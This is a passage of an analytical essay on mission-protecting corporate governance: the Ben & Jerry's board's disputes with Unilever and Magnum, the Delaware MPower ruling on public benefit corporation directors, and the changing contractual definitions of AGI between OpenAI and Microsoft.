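### Sales in the occupied Palestinian territories

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and his territory included Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling in the occupied territories was "inconsistent with our values" and that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not approved this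 addition and told NBC that it violated "the spirit and the letter of the acquisition agreement". Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in particular places, so Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's could have left the settlements only by leaving Israel.

Zinger sued, and Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board then sued Unilever, relying on its power over "the licensing or other use of the Ben & Jerry's trademark". The directors argued that Unilever could not hand over part of a brand they were primarily responsible for safeguarding. Unilever replied that it had kept control of financial and operational decisions, and that the settlement was one of them.

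Both readings have some support in the text. The trademark clause lets the board block actions by the chief executive but does not mention a transfer by the parent company. However, under another clause, Unilever may not prevent the board from fulfilling its obligations.

The scope of the mission is also disputed. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not extend to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, because it had historically concerned sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. They add that the company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan", and that in 2000 Ben & Jerry's agreed to help Unilever sell its ice cream in Israel. But the merger agreement calls its list of priorities "illustrative", and the articles also refer to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". The directors could reasonably think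 that these words covered a military occupation.

The two sides settled in December 2022, before any judge resolved the question. Zinger kept his rights. Unilever promised to "respect and acknowledge" the board's responsibility for the mission and to work in good faith to see it "protected and furthered". It also agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever had to consent to her choices, but could not unreasonably refuse. In a later amendment, it agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or supporting them directly.

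### Statements about Gaza and Donald Trump

The directors sued again in November 2024. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief the company's charity filed jointly with the directors, gives their account. In December 2023 the directors and the company's managers wanted to call publicly for peace in Gaza and an immediate, lasting ceasefire. The brief alleges that Unilever threatened to dismantle the board if it went ahead, and blocked three more statements on Gaza within six months. In January 2025 a Unilever executive allegedly stopped a post about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change because it named Donald Trump.

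The directors said that speaking out was part of the mission for which they had primary responsibility, and that the settlement had confirmed their authority over such statements. Unilever denied censoring the company and argued that the directors had no right to sue under most of the clauses they cited. Nelson Peltz, an investor on Unilever's board, told the Financial Times that the job of Ben and Jerry's was "to sell ice cream, not to make political statements".

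The dispute over the removal of the chief executive, Dave Stever, was about whether Unilever had carried out the required "good faith consultation". According to the directors, Unilever announced its decision to remove him in March 2025, before the required committee existed, and then gave the board four days to respond. Unilever said that Stever had resigned voluntarily.

The settlement set a clearer test for donations, promising that consent would not be "unreasonably withheld". Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable and based on objective evidence. The arbitrator could judge that single decision against the agreed standard without deciding what a social mission required.

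### New rules for directors and the ruling of August 2026

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company, Magnum. Within days, Magnum limited directors to nine years of service, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

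Under the merger agreement, the owner may remove directors at the request of their colleagues and "shall not otherwise remove any member". The directors argued that a rule written to disqualify sitting directors amounts to removing them. Magnum replied that it had lawfully amended the company's bylaws to set eligibility conditions, and that the directors had accepted similar changes in 2022. The directors have the better argument on the purpose of the clause, because a promise not to dismiss people offers little protection if the owner can make them ineligible instead.

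On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over payments they say Unilever missed. Magnum replaces Unilever as the main defendant.

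Castel acknowledged that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). As in the Celgene litigation, much of the case has been about who may sue. The directors had warned that without a right to sue, their authority would depend on Unilever policing itself. The ruling leaves them with much the same problem, and the court has not decided whether blocking the Gaza statements breached the agreement.

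Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes the directors' experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

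The old foundation had said in July that its operations were at risk without more money. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

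### Can guardians harm both investors and the mission?

Fried and Reiter call people "guardians" if they can sacrifice investors' profits for a mission and were not appointed by investors. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because a company that needs money has to please its investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot easily dismiss them and a company cannot design a reward for serving a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Guardians may therefore cost investors money and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They accept that a loss to investors would not by itself mean the arrangement had failed, since advancing the mission may cost investors money.

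The evidence of harm to investors is mixed. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the 2021 announcement, about thirty times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the paper does not separate the two effects. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when even more unrelated news could have affected the price.

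Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion by Gioino's count. These holdings were less than 1 per cent of the company, so the sales probably explain little of the fall. The chief executive's departure is also weak evidence, because it followed a failed takeover bid and Peltz's arrival as an activist investor. The lawsuits, political criticism and time spent on the dispute are easier to attribute to the board's decision.

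Fried and Reiter point out that the board wanted the ice cream out of the occupied territories, and that Zinger can now sell it there permanently. He used to depend on a licence that the company could decline to renew. By that measure, the board's decision backfired. The directors might answer that Ben & Jerry's no longer licenses the sales, and that the settlement provided money for human rights groups and Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter count those payments as a cost that the directors imposed on Unilever. Whether the directors failed depends partly on which results count as part of the mission.

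(Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.)

Defenders of the board can reply that the directors were doing what Unilever had agreed to let them do. A promise to protect a mission only when doing so is convenient would not bind anybody. Unilever knew it was accepting a lasting constraint, and its offer won partly because it accepted one. Its lawyer Ronald Soiefer said that the directors would "always be pushing" for the mission, and that "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock". On this view, public conflict is to be expected when a commitment is binding.

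Unilever contributed to the final result along with the guardians, by giving Zinger permanent rights. The law review article *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the parent company's unchecked power over a subsidiary and argues that the law should impose duties to protect the subsidiary's mission. The same history can therefore support giving guardians either less power or more.

The reply is persuasive about conflict in general, but it does not show that this decision was wise. The directors knew that Unilever controlled operations and opposed leaving Israel, so they had reason to expect it to try to bypass them. Even so, two decades without an open breach count against the view that such boards are bound to fail.

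Fried and Reiter's wider pattern is based on very few companies. They find the same built-in conflict at only two others: OpenAI, where a charitable foundation appoints the directors, and Anthropic, where a large majority of shareholders can dismiss the guardians.

### No agreed test of the mission

The Social Metrics clause was the agreement's only attempt to measure the mission. It set no deadline for choosing the measures, gave no procedure for breaking a deadlock, and named nobody to check the results. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief defends claims under six other parts of the same section but none under the Social Metrics clause.

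The target was also strange. If sales grew by 10 per cent, the measures would have to grow by more, which makes sense for donations or purchases from small farms. If sales fell by 10 per cent, the measures could arguably fall by 5 per cent and still meet the target. It is not obvious how to measure a call for a ceasefire in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that strong rewards for the countable parts of the mission would have drawn effort away from campaigning.

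Without an agreed test, people have judged the company by whatever they think matters most. The company asked staff, suppliers and campaigners whether it was "still on the right track", according to its *2020 Social & Environmental* report. Human Rights Watch looked at the dairy farms in Vermont and found conditions on some in "stark contrast" to the company's commitments on workers' rights. Cohen said in June 2026 that Magnum was destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump. Magnum called the brand a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026).

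The agreement set out who was supposed to speak for the mission, but not how to tell whether they were serving it. Regular independent reports on farm conditions, donations and blocked statements would have given outsiders better evidence than the claims of the directors or the owner, and a record to judge the new board against. The reports could not have settled whether Ben & Jerry's should take a position on Gaza.

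## Must directors maximise the share price? The MPower ruling

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's took their authority from a contract with the company's buyer. Since 2013 Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has offered another way to protect a mission. A company there can become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. On 29 July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what such directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. It held that MPower's directors did not have to seek the best price for shareholders. The court did not have to consider whether students had gained or lost from the deal.

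### What directors of an ordinary company owe

Delaware law does not require directors to maximise today's share price, even at an ordinary company. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) describes their duty as seeking the greatest long-term value for shareholders. They may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Apart from modest charitable gifts, a drug company's directors may give medicine away only if they expect the goodwill to benefit shareholders eventually, not simply because patients need it.

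Yosifon (2026), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, calls this rule well established, though scholars have long disagreed about whether it is a good one. It is also hard to enforce. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and acted in good faith. Directors can describe most generous decisions as good for business in the long run, so few lose in court over them. *Can Entity Law Cure* (2025) argues that existing company law already lets directors follow their consciences, and that the statutes for benefit corporations do no more than that.

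Directors can be sued for neglecting what the company is for. Katharina Pistor's *The Social Costs of Price* (2024) gives the example of Boeing, whose shareholders sued its directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The board had committees for audit and pay but none for safety, and no system for passing engineers' concerns to the directors. The Delaware court let the claim go ahead, and the directors settled before trial. But the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, and the passengers' families had to sue separately.

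The duty becomes stricter when directors sell control of the company. In a 1986 ruling on the takeover of the cosmetics company Revlon, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the company was for sale, the directors had to get the best price they reasonably could for the shareholders. Revlon's board had favoured one bidder partly to protect investors who held the company's debt. Suppose two buyers bid for a vaccine company. One offers $30 a share and plans to close the malaria programme, while the other offers $29 and would keep it. If both bids are equally certain to go through, the board of an ordinary company has to accept the $30 bid.

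Judges also examine these sales more closely, because directors may be tempted to prefer a buyer who will let them keep their jobs. Under this review, called enhanced scrutiny, the court asks whether the directors acted reasonably as well as honestly.

### What the PBC statute changes

The rules for PBCs are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC is still a for-profit company, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance three things:

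- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct
- the public benefit named in the charter

The board of a PBC that made vaccines could therefore accept the $29 bid. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that some practitioners call this a "sweet pill" because it lets a company reject a higher bidder that would drop the mission.

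The statute gives no weights for the three interests. The people who are supposed to benefit cannot enforce them, because directors owe no duty to anyone merely as a beneficiary of the mission or as someone the company affects. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. If a company is worth $10 billion, shareholders therefore need $2 million of shares (0.02 per cent) to sue if it is listed, and $200 million if it is private.

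Directors have strong protection even against shareholders who meet the threshold. Under a safe harbour, the law treats directors as having fulfilled their duties if they informed themselves, were disinterested (had no personal stake in the decision) and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested when she weighs the share price against the mission, so she can count as disinterested even if most of her savings are in those shares.

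At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on the public benefit and on the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. Nobody outside the company has to check the results. The company need not publish the statement or use an independent standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. These requirements still go further than Ben & Jerry's merger agreement, which set no deadline for choosing its Social Metrics.

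PBCs used to be rare among large companies. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon. (Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business since its 2025 conversion.)

### How two lenders gained control of MPower

MPower's mission is to help international students attend American universities and colleges, and it has lent them more than $600 million. It raises the money from banks and other lenders, whose agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. In October 2024 it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the attempt failed.

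Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, owned 25.5 per cent of MPower's common shares and had lent it nearly $109 million. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new financing. In return they wanted the right to convert the existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, which would raise their combined holding to nearly 85 per cent. The final terms set the price at $2.25, about 85 per cent below the $15.50 a share at which MPower had last raised money, in 2021. Another shareholder who owned 10 per cent before the conversion would own about 2 per cent afterwards.

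The board approved the offer provisionally, leaving MPower free to look for others, and then asked three directors with no stake in the deal to examine it. This committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, which it told to look for a similar sum with much less dilution. Gordian opened the company's records to other investors on 6 March and asked for offers by 15 March. According to the shareholders' complaint, Gordian failed to approach likely investors such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and rejected a $20 million offer from a group of existing shareholders. The complaint did not give that offer's terms.

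MPower's lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a shareholder vote, but one of Tilden Park's directors objected. In March the holders of more than half of MPower's shares wrote to the board opposing the deal and asking for a vote. They must have held over two-thirds of the shares not owned by the funds. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a shareholder vote. The funds lent $28.1 million, more than they had first offered, and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new share issues, new debt, mergers and changes of management.

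Shareholders with nearly 30 per cent of the company sued. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duty by failing to look properly for a better deal, and accused the funds of aiding the breach. One plaintiff was Educational Testing Service, the non-profit behind the TOEFL English exam, so at least some plaintiffs probably cared about international students as well as their investment. But according to Morrison Foerster, the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe MPower's company type.

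### Why the court dismissed the claims

Earlier Delaware rulings had left it unclear whether the Revlon rule was a duty on directors or a standard for how closely judges should review their decisions. Cook dealt with these separately. Directors of a PBC must balance price against two other interests, which they cannot do while pursuing the highest price alone, so the duty to get the best price does not apply to them. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the rule would need some modification.

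Judges may still review a sale of control more closely, since directors of a PBC face the same temptations in one as other directors do. Cook suggested that a court might ask whether the directors had balanced the three interests reasonably. He called this "PBC" enhanced scrutiny but left open whether it should apply, because he could decide the case under the safe harbour.

The shareholders had already conceded most of that argument. They accepted that the committee was disinterested and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They also did not claim that the deal was too bad for any sensible person to approve. A court would accept that claim only if the company had received practically nothing in return, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

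The remaining question was whether the committee had informed itself. Cook did not decide how strict this test should be, because the complaint failed even on the stricter version. The complaint criticised the search for a better price but did not allege that the committee had neglected to find out about the effects on students or the mission. Cook also rejected the shareholders' argument that the committee had done no balancing at all, because they had raised it only in a later brief and had no facts to support it. They could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing, but did not.

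The claim that the funds had assisted a breach by the committee also failed, because there was no breach. Glover and Korn point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) that the court did not consider whether the funds, as possible controlling shareholders, had duties of their own.

Morrison Foerster think Cook's reasoning suggests that directors could defend themselves by showing they had considered just one of the three interests. That would be a strange way to enforce a duty to balance all three. A later court could read the ruling more narrowly, as requiring shareholders to say something about the mission as well as the price.

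Even a better complaint might not have led to damages. MPower's charter, as Delaware law allows, protects its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, failing to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Cook wrote in a footnote that this would seem to defeat the shareholders' argument, but the defendants had not relied on the provision, so he did not decide the question.

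MPower's directors would probably have won if it had been an ordinary company. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against them under the charter's protection and a safe harbour that Delaware expanded in 2025. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that this safe harbour covers ordinary companies as well as PBCs. The PBC statute may matter more to a future board that wants to turn down a higher bid to protect its mission. The MPower case involved no such bid, and Morrison Foerster say that the court did not rely on its conclusions about Revlon and that those conclusions will not bind future courts.

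Glover and Korn warned in August that the ruling might be appealed. Appeals must usually be filed within 30 days. The law firm Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, published in September, does not mention an appeal, and the press does not appear to have reported one since.

### One goal or several

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argued that nobody can maximise more than one thing at a time. If managers have several goals and no rule for trading them off, they can justify almost any decision by pointing to whichever goal it served. He therefore wanted companies to have a single goal, which was to maximise their total long-run market value.

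The problem is easy to see in an invented example. Suppose a student lender has to choose between three rescue deals:

| Deal | Value left for existing shareholders | Students funded |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | 1,000 |
| B | $30 million | 1,500 |
| C | $25 million | 900 |

Deal B funds 500 more students than A and costs the shareholders $10 million more, or $20,000 for each extra student. B is better only if funding an extra student is worth more than that. The PBC statute does not set that value, so a board could choose either deal and claim to have balanced the interests properly.

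But a board that chooses C cannot use Jensen's argument as an excuse, because C is worse than A for both shareholders and students, and no exchange rate between their interests is needed to compare the two. The MPower shareholders' complaint was partly of this kind, because they thought a better search would have found the same money on better terms. In a 2014 article that Cook cites, Frederick Alexander and colleagues suggested that courts might check whether a PBC's directors had made a reasonable effort to get the most total value from a sale, while leaving them free to decide how to divide it. A court following that approach could object to C without choosing between A and B. Under the safe harbour, directors who chose C would probably still win, provided they were disinterested and had informed themselves.

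Jensen's single goal of maximising a company's total market value would not have settled the MPower dispute either. That value includes the company's debt as well as its shares. Converting the funds' debt into cheap shares mainly moved value from the other shareholders to the funds, and could have left the total much the same. Jensen also assumed there were no monopolies or uncompensated effects on outsiders. Where these exist, as with patented drugs, market value can rise while society becomes worse off.

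In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) share Jensen's concern that nobody has supplied a method for trading off different groups' interests, and add that directors also get to decide which groups count. They worry about how directors will use this discretion, because executives' pay and future careers depend heavily on what happens to shareholders. Executives therefore have strong reasons to help other groups only when doing so also helps the share price.

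Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence includes a 2019 statement in which the chief executives of many large American companies promised to serve workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They found that most chief executives had signed it without asking their boards for approval, and that the companies' governance guidelines mostly still put shareholders first. They concluded that the statement was mainly for show. They argue that such promises do harm by making executives less accountable to shareholders and reducing the pressure for laws that would help, such as carbon taxes and worker protections.

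The economist Colin Mayer replied that Bebchuk and Tallarita were asking which arrangement would be most profitable, when they should have asked which would be best for society. They answered that they were asking the same question as Mayer and had reached a different conclusion. A stronger defence of PBCs is that their directors have a legal duty to balance competing interests, whereas the 2019 statement imposed no duty on anyone. The MPower ruling leaves that duty with little force. The directors overrode the objections of most shareholders, and the court did not require them to show that anybody else had benefited. The ruling does not show that the directors neglected the students. Keeping the lender in business may well have been the best thing they could do for the students, but the case produced no evidence either way.

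In their 2017 article *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales start from the fact that shareholders care about more than money. They point out that the usual view, that companies should make as much money as they can and let shareholders give it to good causes, fails when harm costs more to repair than to avoid. If a factory earns an extra $1 million by polluting a river, and cleaning the river would cost $3 million, shareholders who care about the river would rather have the factory give up the money. Hart and Zingales suggest letting shareholders vote on such questions to find out what they want.

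The holders of most of MPower's shares had asked for a vote. It would have let those who cared about students say whether they would accept the dilution to keep the company lending. But shareholders might have rejected the deal for purely financial reasons, and students would have suffered if no other lender had come forward. The result of a vote also depends on who owns the shares. If the funds converted their debt, they would have nearly 85 per cent of the votes, however much the other owners cared about the mission.

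### How a PBC could show that it is doing good

Law firms have mostly responded to the ruling by advising directors to keep written records. Wachtell Lipton (2026) say that being a PBC is "not a free pass" and that boards should clearly record the interests they considered. Greco and Guarnera recommend that minutes and board papers cover each of the three interests. These records could help shareholders who ask to see them, since a board that never discussed students would find it harder to claim it had balanced their interests.

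But a lawyer can add a paragraph about students to the minutes of any meeting. If courts treat such paragraphs as evidence of balancing, boards will produce more of them, as Goodhart's law predicts, whether or not they think harder about students. Glover and Korn recognise the risk and say the quality of the discussion will matter more than formal references to each interest.

Even good minutes would show only what the directors discussed, so shareholders would have to rely on the statement MPower must give them every two years to find out whether it was achieving its mission. The board could choose to report the number of loans, which is easy to count. But that number would also rise if MPower lent to students who could have borrowed just as cheaply elsewhere, or to students who would struggle to repay. A better measure would estimate how many students graduated who could not otherwise have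 afforded to enrol, and how much debt they were left with. The statute does not require this estimate, and MPower would have to follow its borrowers for years to produce it.

The statement goes to shareholders, and most of the shares may soon belong to the two funds, which Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* describes as hedge funds. The agreement provided for conversion by the end of 2025, though Cook could not tell from the record whether it had happened. A PBC used to need more than a simple majority of its shareholders to become an ordinary company, but Delaware removed that requirement in 2020. Unless MPower's charter requires a larger majority, the funds' votes and the board's approval would be enough to drop the student mission.

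## OpenAI, Microsoft and the contract definition of AGI

From July 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's contracts with its largest investor, the software company Microsoft, let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology, but Microsoft would lose its rights if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). No agency certifies AGI, so the two companies had to supply their own test, and they changed it more than once. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording of each version.

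| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | How the terms became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Nobody named | OpenAI published its charter |
| 2019 | None published; the licence covered "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI | OpenAI announced the deal in outline |
| 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Press report in 2024, from documents given to investors |
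| October 2025 | A definition in the contract, not published | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | The companies announced the main terms |
| April 2026 | None needed for payments | Nobody | The companies announced the main terms |

### The charter and the first licence

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. The mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely, as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Either definition is good enough to describe a purpose.

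In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power, and it thought building a product would distract it from research. Limiting the licence to pre-AGI technologies let OpenAI raise money from a commercial partner without licensing its most powerful future systems.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone decided whether AGI had arrived, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Declaring AGI early would have let OpenAI keep its best technology or sell it elsewhere, while Microsoft gained from every month of delay. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI reaching superintelligence, sending its investors a cheque for the most they were entitled to and parting ways with them. But OpenAI still had a reason to be careful, because it depended on Microsoft's money and computers.

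A court applying the charter's definition would have had to decide, among other things, how to measure "most" economically valuable work. Suppose office jobs account for 60 per cent of all wages but only 45 per cent of hours worked. A system that outperformed humans at every office job and nothing else would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but less than half measured by hours. If the system then did office work very cheaply, office wages would fall and the jobs it couldn't do would make up a larger share of total wages, so it could stop meeting the definition by wages too.

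The court would also have had to choose which humans to use for comparison, such as average workers or the best in each field. It might have avoided all this by asking only whether OpenAI had decided in good faith. Microsoft would then have had little protection against a sincere but generous reading of the charter.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in terms of profit. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to the documents, those profits were about $100 billion. Neither company had disclosed the agreement.

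In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its access to OpenAI's technology, the revenue sharing and its exclusive rights would all continue "for the duration of our contract through 2030". The announcement's summary of these terms did not mention an AGI test.

The profit test protected Microsoft by making it much harder for OpenAI to declare early that it had reached AGI. To end the licence, OpenAI would have needed a system that could earn enough to repay its early investors in full, not just an impressive research result.

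A court could also have enforced this test more easily than the charter's words. Judges regularly estimate future profits when they award damages or value a company. They can order a company to produce its accounts and forecasts, and hear accountants for both sides. The two sides can often narrow an argument about profit to a few disputed sums, whereas experts on intelligence may not agree on what to count.

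The reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn them first, and the result would have depended heavily on forecasts. A system that earned $10 billion a year would generate $100 billion in ten years, if no better system replaced it. The reported wording gave no time limit, so almost any profitable system would eventually pass. A court would also have had to decide which costs to deduct. If a system earned $30 billion a year and OpenAI spent $35 billion developing its successor, the company would make a loss even though the system itself was very profitable.

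Profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. A chat assistant with modest abilities could meet the contract's definition of AGI by making a profit of $50 from each of two billion users. If several rivals sold equally good systems at close to cost, even a system that outperformed humans at nearly everything might not qualify. Lower electricity prices could also raise a system's profit enough for it to qualify, without improving what it can do.

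The test is also a poor measure of benefit. If OpenAI's system designed a malaria vaccine and the company gave the design away, the profit would be zero however many lives the vaccine saved. As with Gilead's hepatitis C drugs, the measure would count only what customers paid. The charter's definition describes when AGI arrives but not whether humanity is better off, so OpenAI could have met either definition without fulfilling its mission.

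The best defence of the profit test is that it was meant to protect Microsoft's investment, not to measure ability or benefit. Microsoft had put in a lot of money and wanted to be sure that OpenAI could not cut off its access before the technology was valuable enough to pay investors back. The test achieved this reasonably well, but calling the result AGI caused trouble because OpenAI's charter uses that term for something else.

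### A panel of experts

In October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company. Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new agreement OpenAI would still declare that AGI had arrived, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. The finding affected several of Microsoft's rights:

- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to selling access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
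- Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- It would keep access to models and products through 2032, even after AGI.
- It would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, though OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period.

OpenAI would therefore still have benefited from an early finding of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft had less to lose than before. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI also brought their interests a little closer together. At the reported rate of 20 per cent, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 billion on revenue of $50 billion. If a finding of AGI ended that payment, OpenAI would keep the $10 billion and Microsoft's share of that gain would be worth about $2.7 billion, so Microsoft would still lose about $7.3 billion, ignoring tax.

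OpenAI also had one reason to delay declaring AGI, because a delay would have kept limits on computing power in place for Microsoft. These limits applied to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it. They were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The panel protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI too early, but offered little protection if OpenAI declared it too late, because the panel would act only after a declaration. In a lawsuit, a judge would probably have focused on whether the experts were independent and had followed the agreed procedure, leaving the panel to decide the harder question of what counted as AGI. In February 2026 the companies announced that "the contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, but did not give the definition. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the experts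 would apply the $100 billion test, the charter's words or something else.

### Payments without an AGI test

On 27 April 2026 the companies removed AGI from the payment terms. OpenAI would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement did not give the percentage OpenAI would pay, but CNBC reported it as 20 per cent, citing an unnamed source, according to Quartz (2026). Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded from the new wording that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

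The payments no longer depend on whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in return for a cap and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft no longer risks losing its income to an early finding that AGI has arrived. If they disagree about the payments, a court will need OpenAI's revenue, the percentage, the cap and the relevant dates. In the same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles that give AGI less weight than the charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

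The clause ended shortly before it might have mattered. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI said that one of its models had produced groundbreaking results in mathematics by November. Mathematics is a small part of paid work and earns little profit, so those results alone would satisfy neither the charter's definition nor the profit test. But OpenAI and Microsoft would have had much to dispute if the clause had still been in force.

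### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's agreement to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, announced in February 2026, also contained a secret milestone. Amazon's filings with the American securities regulator, which the technology site GeekWire examined, show that $15 billion was due by the end of March. Amazon could invest the remaining $35 billion at any time, but had to invest it in either of two cases. The first was a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition the companies blacked out, after which Amazon had five business days to invest. The second was OpenAI filing to list on the stock market and notifying Amazon. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended.

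The Verge and others speculated that the hidden milestone was the arrival of AGI. Altman seemed to rule this out when he told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", but a payment that starts when AGI arrives would be consistent with his remark. Outsiders cannot tell from the filings whether the milestone concerned technology, revenue or something else.

A listing is much easier to verify because a public filing has a date. It also makes commercial sense as a trigger because investors can sell listed shares more easily. But OpenAI could list at a high price after a year without technical progress, or stay private through a year of great discoveries. The incentives also differ from those in the drug mergers, where the company that owed the money controlled the milestone and gained from delay. OpenAI would receive the money and could choose when to file, so the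 commitment gave it a reason to list sooner.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

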